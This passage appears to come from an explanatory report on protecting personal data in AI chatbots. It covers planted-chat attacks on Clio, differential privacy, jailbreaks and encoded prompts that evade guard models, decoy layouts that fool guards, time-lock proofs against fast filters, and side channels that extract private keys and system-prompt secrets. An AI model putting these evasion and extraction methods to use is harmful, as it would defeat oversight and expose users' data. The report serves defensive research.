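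Claude's summaries kept the person's gender in 53% of cases and age in 22%, despite the instruction to omit personal information. In a further test, the attacker tried to steal access keys from 100 chats about programming and succeeded with 56. The other 44 attempts failed because the summaries had left the keys out.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the final check by giving the checking model 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them, and more than half received the best possible privacy score. Its reasoning was that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender were common information, so it applied the same narrow definition of personal data as a PII detector.

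The attack worked better when the attacker knew more symptoms. It worked less well when Clio analysed more chats, because the target's chat was then less likely to be placed in the planted group. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker got a sure answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was and described improvements it was considering. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that three outside research teams had each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. It also published the resulting group descriptions.

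Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) calls an attack using planted chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to survive random sampling, form a group and get past human reviewers.

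Random sampling is the strongest of these defences. An attacker can plant more chats so that some are sampled, but cannot make Anthropic select the target's chat. If a study draws one conversation in 1,000, a target with a single relevant chat has a 99.9% chance of being left out. Human review looks weaker, since Annamalai and colleagues also built a version of the attack that disguised the disease as part of an innocuous research topic. They reply to Anthropic that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that criminals already send Claude large numbers of automated chats.

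Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to re-identify users from the published descriptions. They identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that a reader cannot easily name users from these descriptions. The test did not cover planted chats, because the researchers worked from finished studies. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, so an attacker would need more chats and accounts.

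### Placeholders, substitutes and rewriting

A placeholder such as "[PERSON]" hides a value that the detector has found, but it doesn't limit what the recipient can infer from the surrounding text. Wen and Li compared placeholders with stronger changes on 143 interviews, all of which at least one model had already identified. The table shows the average share of interviews identified after each change, across 12 combinations of models and settings.

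| Change to the interview | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model redacts identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one attacker could still identify 85.3% of the people. A job description combined with a project and a period of years can identify someone without a name. Telling the attacking model not to identify anyone reduced the average further, to 21.6%, but a real attacker would leave that instruction out.

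False details worked well partly because the software that inserted them had a list of true facts about each person, which an ordinary filter would not have. Some models still named the right person, attributing the resulting contradictions to transcription errors. False details can also lead an attacker to an innocent person, and they make the text unreliable for anyone who needs the facts.

A milder approach replaces only the PII with realistic substitutes. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program on the user's own computer that swaps a real name for an invented one before sending a message to a chatbot, then restores the real name in the reply. On a measure of similarity in meaning, substitutes scored 94.85% and placeholders 81.59%. A language model asked to recover the original values from 100 messages recovered none from the substitutes and 1.53% from the placeholders.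 The test did not measure whether the model could identify the writers from the rest of the text. If the detector misses a real name, that name is hard to tell from invented ones but stands out among placeholders.

Some tasks need the real value. If a filter replaced Paul's street in the search for physiotherapists, Ruth would get results for the wrong area. For such searches, Jathanna's program normally keeps the street and changes the house number by two to eight. The results stay useful, but the search company still learns roughly where Paul lives.

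Placeholders barely affect performance in other tasks. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then tested them on redacted versions of case documents that contained an average of 86 private items each. The best model's F1 score was 0.86 with both the original text and labelled placeholders. This prediction rarely depends on the applicant's name, whereas drafting a letter requires a name.

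Rewriting goes further by changing the passages around the identifiers. *AURA*, a method from *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), masks identifying details and has a language model reconstruct the surrounding text. It kept 72.0% to 76.1% of the useful facts and left the fewest people identifiable among the compared methods that did not use differential privacy (explained below). Like the other methods that change individual texts, it makes the tested attackers less successful but does not guarantee protection against a better-informed attacker.

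### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on what an attacker knows. It applies to a calculation on a collection of records, and requires the result to be almost as likely whether or not any one record is included. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it as follows. A randomised calculation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

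Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. When δ is zero, adding a record can multiply a probability by at most about 1.11 if ε is 0.1, 2.7 if ε is 1, and 22,000 if ε is 10. A guarantee with a large ε may therefore give little protection.

The usual method is to add random noise to counts. Suppose 40 chats in a collection mention diabetes, or 41 if Paul's is included. The software adds a random whole number k, which may be negative, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). To publish 43, it must add 3 if Paul's chat is absent and 2 if it is present. Adding 2 is e^ε times as likely as adding 3, which is the most the definition allows. Someone who sees 43 therefore learns very little about whether Paul's chat was in the collection.

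Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies this to a system like Clio. It forms groups with a differentially private method and adds noise to their sizes. A language model then assigns each sampled chat up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the group's description receives only the most frequent keywords, never the chats. A prompt injection can therefore influence the description only through a few keywords.

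Adding noise for privacy makes Urania's results less detailed. Liu and colleagues found that the results included 91% of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio when no noise was added, 72% at the loosest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest. Between the loosest and strictest settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, so uncommon uses of the chatbot largely disappeared. Even the strictest setting is not very strict, because the ε values of its steps add up to 5, which allows one chat to multiply the probability of a given result by up to 148.

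Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with a far looser ε of 25. When the attacker named a disease, the answer was right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At an ε of 50, the attacker was right between 58% and 100% of the time.

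Google has since used Urania on real prompts for making and editing images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). The paper states that the summaries will not contain personal data even if the keywords do, but differential privacy guarantees only that no single conversation can change the summaries much. A detail that appears in thousands of conversations can still get through. So can one that a single user repeats often, because Urania protects each conversation separately. For a user with ten conversations, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 10. A filter added around the calculation can also break the guarantee if its behavior depends on the original records.

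Differential privacy cannot help with Ruth's request. It limits how much an output can depend on any one person's data, and a useful summary of Paul's emails has to depend heavily on what Paul wrote.

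## Why can guard models be evaded, and how far does hardening help?

A guard model classifies text by its meaning, so it can catch personal data that no list of PII types covers. If an operator asked one whether a message would let colleagues recognise someone, it might flag the sentence about the forklift driver's knee operation. But someone trying to evade the guard can keep changing the message until it gets through.

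Most research on evasion concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should prevent. Researchers have mostly tested them with requests about weapons, crime and violence, and seldom with personal data. But the weaknesses come from how filters work, so they matter for personal data too.

### Jailbreaks against complete systems

Many jailbreak studies test a model with no filters around it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested complete systems, in which a filter checks both the prompt and the reply. They paired each of 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with one about how bomb technology has evolved. They ran ten published attacks against seven models and six filters, and counted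 a prompt as passing only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply.

The filters stopped most attacks, including some that worked more than 90% of the time on an unprotected model. Of the six filters, Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, letting through fewer than 5% of the prompts in most tests. The researchers also gave each filter the original requests, without any jailbreak.

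| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Prompt Guard flagged every request, including harmless ones, so its success against jailbreaks means little. The result for o3 is more informative, but o3 flagged one in seven harmless requests and took seven seconds. The harmless requests were deliberately close to harmful topics, so ordinary office traffic would probably cause fewer false positives. But privacy was the second most common topic among them, after physical harm, so an assistant that handles many innocent questions about people may see more false positives than most assistants.

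The overall pattern in the published pass rates is more reliable than any single figure, because some of the figures cannot be right. For one attack on GPT-4o, the paper lists Prompt Guard as catching 99% of prompts at the input but letting 29% through both checks, when at most 1% could have passed both.

A larger limitation is that researchers designed most of these attacks to defeat a model, without considering a filter. An attacker who knows there is a filter can look for its weaknesses.

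### When the filter and the model read different text

A filter may check text in one form while the main model acts on another. Unusual spacing and spelled-out digits have already caused OpenAI's Privacy Filter to miss PII. A guard model can likewise miss a request encoded in a way that the main model can decode and the guard cannot. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 2 on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. The guard let through 34% of them as written and between 66% and 88% after encoding, depending on the method.

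The same mismatch can arise after the model has answered. If formatting marks split a phone number in the raw text, the filter checks only fragments of it. The marks may disappear when the application builds the page, and Ruth then sees the whole number.

Normalisation can counter some evasion by undoing disguises before the filter checks the text, as PerceptFence does with look-alike characters. Software can also remove invisible characters and decode common encodings. Normalisation works best if the operator also passes the normalised text to the main model, so that both process the same text. If the model receives the original instead, a disguise that normalisation handles wrongly can still cause the filter and the model to interpret the text differently.

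Normalisation can damage harmless text. Replacing Cyrillic letters with similar Latin ones would garble a Russian name, and removing the spaces between digits can join two order numbers into something that resembles a card number. Normalisation also handles only the disguises that its programmers anticipated, so an attacker can invent a new one.

The filter should check replies after the application has made all its conversions, using the text that will appear on screen or in the network request. If that text contains a readable phone number, the filter can catch it even if the attacker disguised the request. The check fails if the model has disguised the reply too. Disguised replies can also mislead testers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's guard models, converted them into plain English before grading because a grader might otherwise mistake a successful attack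 for gibberish.

### A small filter guarding a large model

A guard has to check every message, so operators usually choose one much smaller and faster than the main model. A small guard may not understand a request that the main model can follow, and even a capable one may not have time to work it out. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could exploit this gap in four deployed chat products. Three others, which appeared to check their output as well as their input, resisted the attack.

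Using a stronger guard for everything is slow and expensive. In tests by Xin and colleagues, o3 took about 260 times as long as Llama Guard and cost almost a cent per sample. A cascade reduces the expense by having a cheap filter check every message and send only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. The cheap filter can flag messages readily because a flag only triggers a second check. But an attack it misses never reaches the stronger filter.

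### Judging the question and answer together

Anthropic has tried to close both gaps in its constitutional classifiers. These are guard models that it trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, this version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

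Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways attackers got past that design. They could scatter a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, which defeated the input classifier. They could also have the model answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had read the question, which defeated the output classifier.

The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which checks the model's reply as the model generates it, along with the preceding conversation. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

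| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe in the last row is what makes that design cheap. As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

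p(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system then combined the probe's and classifier's scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. This works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

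A probe also reduces the mismatch between filter and model. It reads the main model's processing of the text, so a separate, smaller model does not have to decode disguised text by itself. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can add a probe. An office that uses a model through another company's service has to rely on whatever the provider has installed.

The savings in computation are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts succeed independently, that rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found an attack on the final design that answered all eight questions in similar detail to an unprotected model. Experts outside the paid programme found such attacks on the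 two-classifier cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to personal data. Someone seeking weapons information needs a long and accurate answer, but disguising the request makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with difficult science questions, of which Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in ordinary use, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Copying out a phone number takes no such reasoning, so a disguise would probably hinder a data thief much less. Anthropic also trained the probe to look for consistent signs of harm across 16 tokens, and a phone number can be shorter than that.

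### Disclosure over several messages

A filter that checks each message separately can pass a series of replies that together reveal something none of them reveals alone. Suppose someone asks an office assistant, in three separate chats, who works nights, who can drive a forklift, and which night workers were away in March. Each answer is an ordinary staffing detail, but together they show that Paul was absent. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "mosaic prompts" for requests that split up a forbidden answer in this way. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) shows that a language model can divide up the question and combine the answers automatically.

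Giving the filter the whole conversation helps when the requests are all in one chat. One attack that Xin and colleagues tested starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. With GPT-4o as the main model, o3 let through 1% of these attempts, Llama Guard let through 4%, and InjecGuard let through 48%. A guard can therefore still miss many of these attacks when it has the whole conversation.

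An attacker can also use separate chats, several accounts or different companies' models, so no single filter receives all the pieces. An operator could record the information each account has already received, but that record would itself be a store of personal data. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes limiting the total amount of forbidden information that answers can reveal, and enforcing that limit by randomizing some answers. This gives a guarantee, but a stricter limit makes the answers less useful.

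### When the guard judges the wrong text

A language model used as a guard receives its task and the text it must judge as one stream, so it is vulnerable for the same reason that the main model is vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker's text can exploit this weakness in a guard even if it contains no command.

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) describes an attack that imitates the layout of the guard's own task, which can cause the guard to judge a harmless decoy passage instead of the harmful request. Most tests used Shieldstral, a guard that Mistral released in August 2026. Shieldstral flagged 75 harmful requests when it saw them alone, but passed all 75 when the imitation was present. It still flagged all 75 when the only addition was a command to disregard the request. The attack failed when the decoy was itself clearly harmful. These results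 suggest that the guard applied its usual standard to the wrong text.

Kanwat tested five guards and found an attack on each that got at least 93% of the flagged items through. Kanwat chose the best of 52 kinds of attack after seeing the results, and a real attacker might not pick the best one first.

Simple defences did little. Adding a warning to Shieldstral's instructions made no difference, and 88% to 93% of the requests still got through when the suspicious labels were altered or removed, or when the content was surrounded with a random marker. A separate detector that searched for imitation layouts caught all those on its list, but 23% of attacks in a wider test got through, and all of these used labels in languages the list did not cover. With the detector in place, the system also flagged 59% of harmless structured documents, such as forms and chat logs.

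Training the guard on hostile structure worked better. Kanwat created 16,250 examples, including attacks, unaltered requests and harmless documents with a similar layout. The training taught the guard to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part:

target(c) = max(f₀(c), f₀(s₁), f₀(s₂), …)

Here c is the whole text, s₁ and s₂ are its parts, and f₀ is the untrained guard's score for each part alone. If the untrained guard scores a harmful request 0.95, a decoy 0.01 and the two combined 0.02, the trained guard learns to score the combination 0.95.

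Taking the highest score prevents the training from creating a new weakness. Kanwat also trained a version to copy the score of the original text alone. This version resisted the original attack nearly as well, but it flagged only 0.8% of texts in which the harmful passage was in the imitation and the rest was harmless. The version trained on the highest score flagged all of them.

Training cut Shieldstral's failure rate from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on attacks with layouts and decoys it had not seen before. The training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card and barely changed how often the guard flagged ordinary harmless text. Llama Guard 3 had worse side effects. Its failure rate fell from 82% to 2.5%, but the rate at which it flagged harmless text containing a harmless imitation rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

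Kanwat then attacked the trained guard with a program that had access to the guard's score. The program made small changes to the attack and kept those that lowered the score, using at most 300 queries for each harmful request. It got 47 of 50 requests past the guard, usually with arrangements that had been rare in training. Trying hundreds of fixed attacks without using the score to refine them succeeded on only four of the 50.

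Marking the start and end of the content with special tokens that nobody can type reduced the program's successes from 47 to 34, though this result comes from a single training run. In 26 of the original 47 cases, the program could also succeed by adding only harmless text, without imitating the guard's task layout. Much of the remaining weakness therefore has a different cause, and protecting the layout would not remove it.

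An operator can make such a search harder by hiding the guard's scores and keeping its trained version private, but an attacker who sees which messages pass still learns something from each attempt. Kanwat advises operators to train their guards and never to act on a guard's verdict alone. Even without an attack, Shieldstral caught only 47% of the harmful items in a general test, and training barely changed that figure.

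### The cost of strictness

An operator can also make a guard stricter by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm. As the Unit 42 example showed, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its guard flags 95% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless requests.

It catches 95 attacks but also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so 98% of the 5,095 alarms are false. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, finding the 95 attacks takes about 170 hours.

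Better recall would barely reduce the share of false alarms. With perfect recall, the guard would catch five more attacks, and 98% of its alarms would still be false. Lowering the false positive rate has much more effect. At a rate of 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alarms, or 84% of all alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the guard could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic, a figure that includes any justified refusals.

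A second filter can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 90 of the 95 attacks but only 25 of the 5,000 harmless requests. But two filters with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Requiring both to agree also lets about five more attacks through.

### Limits on filtering outputs

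Hardening makes attacks more difficult, but it does not show that a filter can stop all of them. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter that judges a model's output by its meaning can guarantee this.

Part of their argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as stealing files. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines. Even under that assumption, a filter could recognise many harmful programs, but there would always be some programs it could not judge.

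The argument about disguised text is more relevant to personal data. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the user can decode the answer but the filter has no access to the code. It also assumes that an encoded forbidden answer is itself forbidden, since the user can recover the content. If the filter forbids some outputs, then for any output it allows, there is a code that turns a forbidden answer into exactly that text. A filter that sees only the output cannot detect whether the user has such a code, so to be safe it must forbid every allowed output too, which means it can only forbid everything or allow everything.

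Two different permitted replies can carry information, because a user can treat one as 0 and the other as 1. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, so 34 such replies would be enough to transmit it. This works only if the input filter allows the instructions for this encoding.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not always be able to achieve these worst cases. To split up a forbidden answer, for example, an attacker must know how the pieces fit together. The result about codes also does not cover a filter that receives both the input and the output, as Anthropic's exchange classifiers do. An operator can still restrict replies to an approved list, or control which data the model can access. An approved list makes the assistant much less useful, and if it contains more than one reply, the replies can still be used as a code.

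### Limits on fast filters

Ball and colleagues studied input filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its creator can solve quickly but everyone else has to work through step by step. In the version they use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

Solution = r^(2^t) mod n

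Suppose r is 2, t is 10 and n is 33. Someone who knows only these numbers starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 33, getting 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The creator also knows that 33 is 3 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Dividing 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. A real puzzle uses an n too large to factor and a t large enough to make the squaring slow.

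A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely words. In the proof, the attacker has a model write a harmless-looking prompt, but replaces the random numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful instruction that the puzzle's solution unlocks. The replacements look random, so the prompt looks like any other the model might write. The main model works backwards from the prompt to recover the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, solves the puzzle and carries out the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the main model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

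The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide such a puzzle. It also assumes that the filter cannot use the main model's internals. Most importantly, it requires the main model to do the decoding. An earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), acknowledges that this model may behave in a contrived way. It also proves a stronger result: if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key, even a filter slower than the model fails.

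Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This goes further than their proof, which shows only that some models can defeat every fast outside filter. A developer may still protect a particular model with a filter of comparable power, or with one that reads the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does using little compute.

A related proof covers output filters, even those that run for longer than the main model. It applies when the harm is hard to recognise from the answer, as with a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. If the harm is easy to check, the proof does not apply and an output filter can work. For personal data, the difficulty of checking depends on what the filter has to find. Software can easily compare a reply with the phone numbers in a staff directory, if the number appears in a form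 it can normalise. Deciding whether a paragraph identifies Paul is much harder, because that depends on what its readers already know.

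## How can a filter itself leak personal data?

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot on its website. To protect patients, a filter compares each reply with the patient list and blocks any reply that names someone on it. A visitor asks for a birthday greeting for a neighbour, Maria Lindt, and the chatbot refuses. When the visitor repeats the request with an invented name, the chatbot writes the greeting. The visitor can now be fairly sure from the filter's behaviour that Maria Lindt is a patient, even if the language model never had access to patient records.

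Security researchers call this a side channel, a leak through a system's observable behaviour, such as a refusal or a delay, rather than through the content it returns. The visitor has also carried out membership inference, which means working out whether a given record is in a dataset.

Any filter whose decision depends on secret data has this problem, because each block or pass reveals something about that data. To test for this, the clinic can imagine two copies of the system, one with Maria Lindt on the patient list and one without. If any request gets a visibly different response from the two copies, the filter leaks. A filter that blocks every personal name passes the test, and so does an ordinary PII detector, since its decision depends only on the text it is checking.

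A filter that makes mistakes can still reveal a lot about who is a patient. Suppose 2% of the town's adults are patients, and the filter blocks greetings to all of them and to the 1% of other adults who share a patient's name. A block then raises the probability that someone is a patient from 2% to 67%, and a greeting that gets through proves that the person is not a patient.

To fix this leak, the chatbot has to respond the same way to patients' and non-patients' names. Rewording the refusal doesn't help if other names still get greetings. The clinic could have the chatbot decline to write about any named private person, but it would then refuse many harmless requests. Refusing some non-patients' names at random protects patients less, because a visitor can ask again. If the filter refuses non-patients' names 10% of the time, choosing at random for each request, only one non-patient in 1,000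 would be refused three times in a row.

### Filters that block memorised text

Some AI developers check replies against data that may be secret. To stop a model from repeating its training text, a memorisation filter compares the model's output with that text and blocks matches. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter of this type. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, estimated that it blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of training code.

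They also built a stricter filter of their own. Each time the model proposes a token, software checks whether that token and the ones just before it form a sequence from the training text. If so, the model must choose another. The software stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a sequence it contains. The table for 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out sequences that occurred just once.

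This design misses near-copies. When the filter blocked the exact next token, the model often produced a misspelling, different spacing or "&" instead of "and", and then continued the memorised passage. Copilot's filter failed to stop it from reproducing a well-known piece of code when the request used French variable names. In the worst case, counting near-copies as well as exact copies doubled the number of memorised passages that Ippolito and colleagues found. A near-copy of personal data can do as much harm as an exact one, since a phone number with different spacing still works. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites recent work in which production models still output training text despite safeguards.

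### How blocked text reveals the training data

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that a memorisation filter can also leak through its decisions. If the filter blocks every exact copy of the training text, any passage that appears in a reply is not in that text. A passage that does not appear is harder to interpret, because the filter may have blocked it or the model may have been unlikely to write it.

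An attacker can tell these explanations apart. If users can switch the filter off, as in Copilot, the attacker compares the replies with and without it. If the filter is always on, the attacker writes a prompt in which the passage is by far the most likely continuation. If the passage still does not appear, the filter has almost certainly blocked it, which means the passage is in the training text.

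Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on Copilot, using dated changes to a popular open-source program. With its filter on, Copilot could produce all the code added after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected training data that month. The attack worked although GitHub had not published the filter's design. The filter probably also blocks approximate matches, which caused some errors for older code. The code was public, so the test exposed no one's secrets.

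In a further experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues added a filter to GPT-Neo, a family of freely available language models. The filter contained every 20-token sequence in the models' training text. They then added 1,000 private keys to the filter, which are long strings of random characters that give their holder access to a computer. The models had never been trained on these keys, so they could not have memorised them.

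Every key file of this type starts with the same header, so the attack began there and tested possible next tokens one at a time. When the filter blocked a token, the attack added it to the key and moved on to the next position. Each test was more than 99.9% accurate, but with over 10,000 possible tokens, that could still leave several wrong candidates at each position. The attack therefore kept extending each candidate and discarded it once the filter blocked none of its continuations. It saved time by trying common tokens first.

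The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 queries on average. The success rate was almost the same for the smallest model (90.3%) and one more than 20 times its size (89.8%), as one would expect if the information came from the filter.

The attack is feasible because the filter confirms each piece separately. Someone guessing a whole ten-digit phone number may need ten billion attempts. If a filter confirms one digit at a time, 100 attempts are enough, ten for each digit. The attacker must know the text just before the number, but this text is easy to find out if the number comes from a standard form.

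### What a query limit buys

An operator can slow the attack by limiting how many queries each account may send. The table shows how long 340,000 queries would take.

| Daily limit per account | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 years | 34 days |
| 1,000 | 340 days | 3.4 days |
| 10,000 | 34 days | 8 hours |

A limit of 1,000 a day seriously hinders someone with one account, but not someone with 100. It protects short secrets even less, since the 100 attempts needed to guess a phone number would fit within one day's allowance at any of these limits. Stricter limits also interfere with legitimate heavy users, such as a company that processes its mail automatically.

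Error messages can make the attack easier. Google Cloud's documentation for its Gemini models explains how developers can read the reason for a block from the response. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, a documentation page for a third-party programming library, lists separate codes for sensitive PII and for "recitation", which means repeating existing text. An attacker who received a recitation code would know that the filter had stopped the reply, and so would not need to make the passage the most likely continuation. The list links this code to copyright, so the filter may mostly protect published works, which would make the leak less serious. A single generic code for every block would be safer, but developers would find it harder to work out why a harmless request had failed.

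Another remedy is to leave the secret out of the filter. A table that omits sequences occurring only once, like the one Ippolito and colleagues built, can't be used to confirm a phone number that appears once in the training text, but it also can't stop the model from repeating that number. Removing personal data before training avoids both problems, but only for the data the detector finds.

Someone who steals the table can test guesses on their own computer, without using the chatbot and with no query limit. An operator should therefore protect a filter's list as carefully as the records it came from.

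### Why a filter can undo differential privacy

A developer might train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of a result, and then add a memorisation filter for extra safety. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that the filter voids the privacy guarantee for the system as a whole.

Suppose that without Paul's record in the training data, an attacker can get the system to produce a certain sentence with probability p. If the record contains that sentence, the filter blocks it and the probability falls to zero. The definition of differential privacy then requires:

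p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

So δ, which is supposed to be a tiny allowance for exceptions, must be at least p. If the attacker can get the sentence 90% of the time, δ must be at least 0.9, and almost nothing is left of the guarantee. Adding more noise during training does not help, because the filter reads the original text.

Filters that clean training data can also leak personal data. Developers remove duplicates because models memorise repeated text more readily. But an attacker who can add material to the training data can plant a copy of a target record. If the filter deletes every copy of a duplicated item, it deletes the planted copy only when the target is also there. The attacker can then infer that the target was in the data if the finished model has not learned the planted copy. In a test with images, this attack identified 98% of the targets that were in the training data and wrongly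 flagged one in 10,000 of those that were not. A comparable attack without deduplication found 4%.

Deduplication also weakened differentially private training. With 256 planted near-copies, a system with a nominal ε of 1 had a true ε of at least 7.5, so one record could multiply the probability of a result by about 1,800 instead of 2.7. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because keeping repeated data exposes far more. To state a correct guarantee, a developer has to include the filter in the privacy calculation and then either report weaker protection or add more noise.

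### A shared log of everyone's queries

Some attacks require many similar queries, so an operator may keep a record of recent queries and reject new ones that resemble them. If each account has a separate record, an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Some defences therefore compare each query with those from all users.

Anyone can then find out whether someone else has sent a particular query by sending it too. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a published defence that stores a fingerprint of each image users submit. They submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then used the filter's responses to distinguish these from 1,000 others without error. The test used small photographs, and a text filter might give a less certain answer. But if Ruth's employer ran such a filter on its office assistant, a colleague could submit a question about Paul's sick leave and learn from a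 rejection that someone had already asked it.

The same problem affects systems that detect AI-written text by storing every reply a model has given. If someone can check whether a letter matches a stored reply, they can learn whether another user had the model write it.

Keeping separate records for each user closes this leak but weakens the defence. If the filter acts on the fiftieth similar query from one account, an attacker with 100 accounts can send 4,900 similar queries without being stopped. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest instead that the filter act only after a random number of similar queries. An attacker would then learn less about any one user from a single rejection, but they did not test this.

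### When the model's own refusal leaks

Putting a clinic's patient list in the model's instructions with an order never to reveal it, instead of using a separate filter, is a poor way to keep the list secret. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them to protect it. An AI agent working with a human researcher extracted the code from 296 of them.

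A model that withholds a confidential code can still reveal parts of it by refusing. Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat lists of three-character strings. When no string came from the code, all three complied in all 20 attempts. When one string was a piece of the code, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused in 8 of 20 attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 10, while Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. MiMo sometimes explained that an item overlapped with confidential information, which made the leak explicit.

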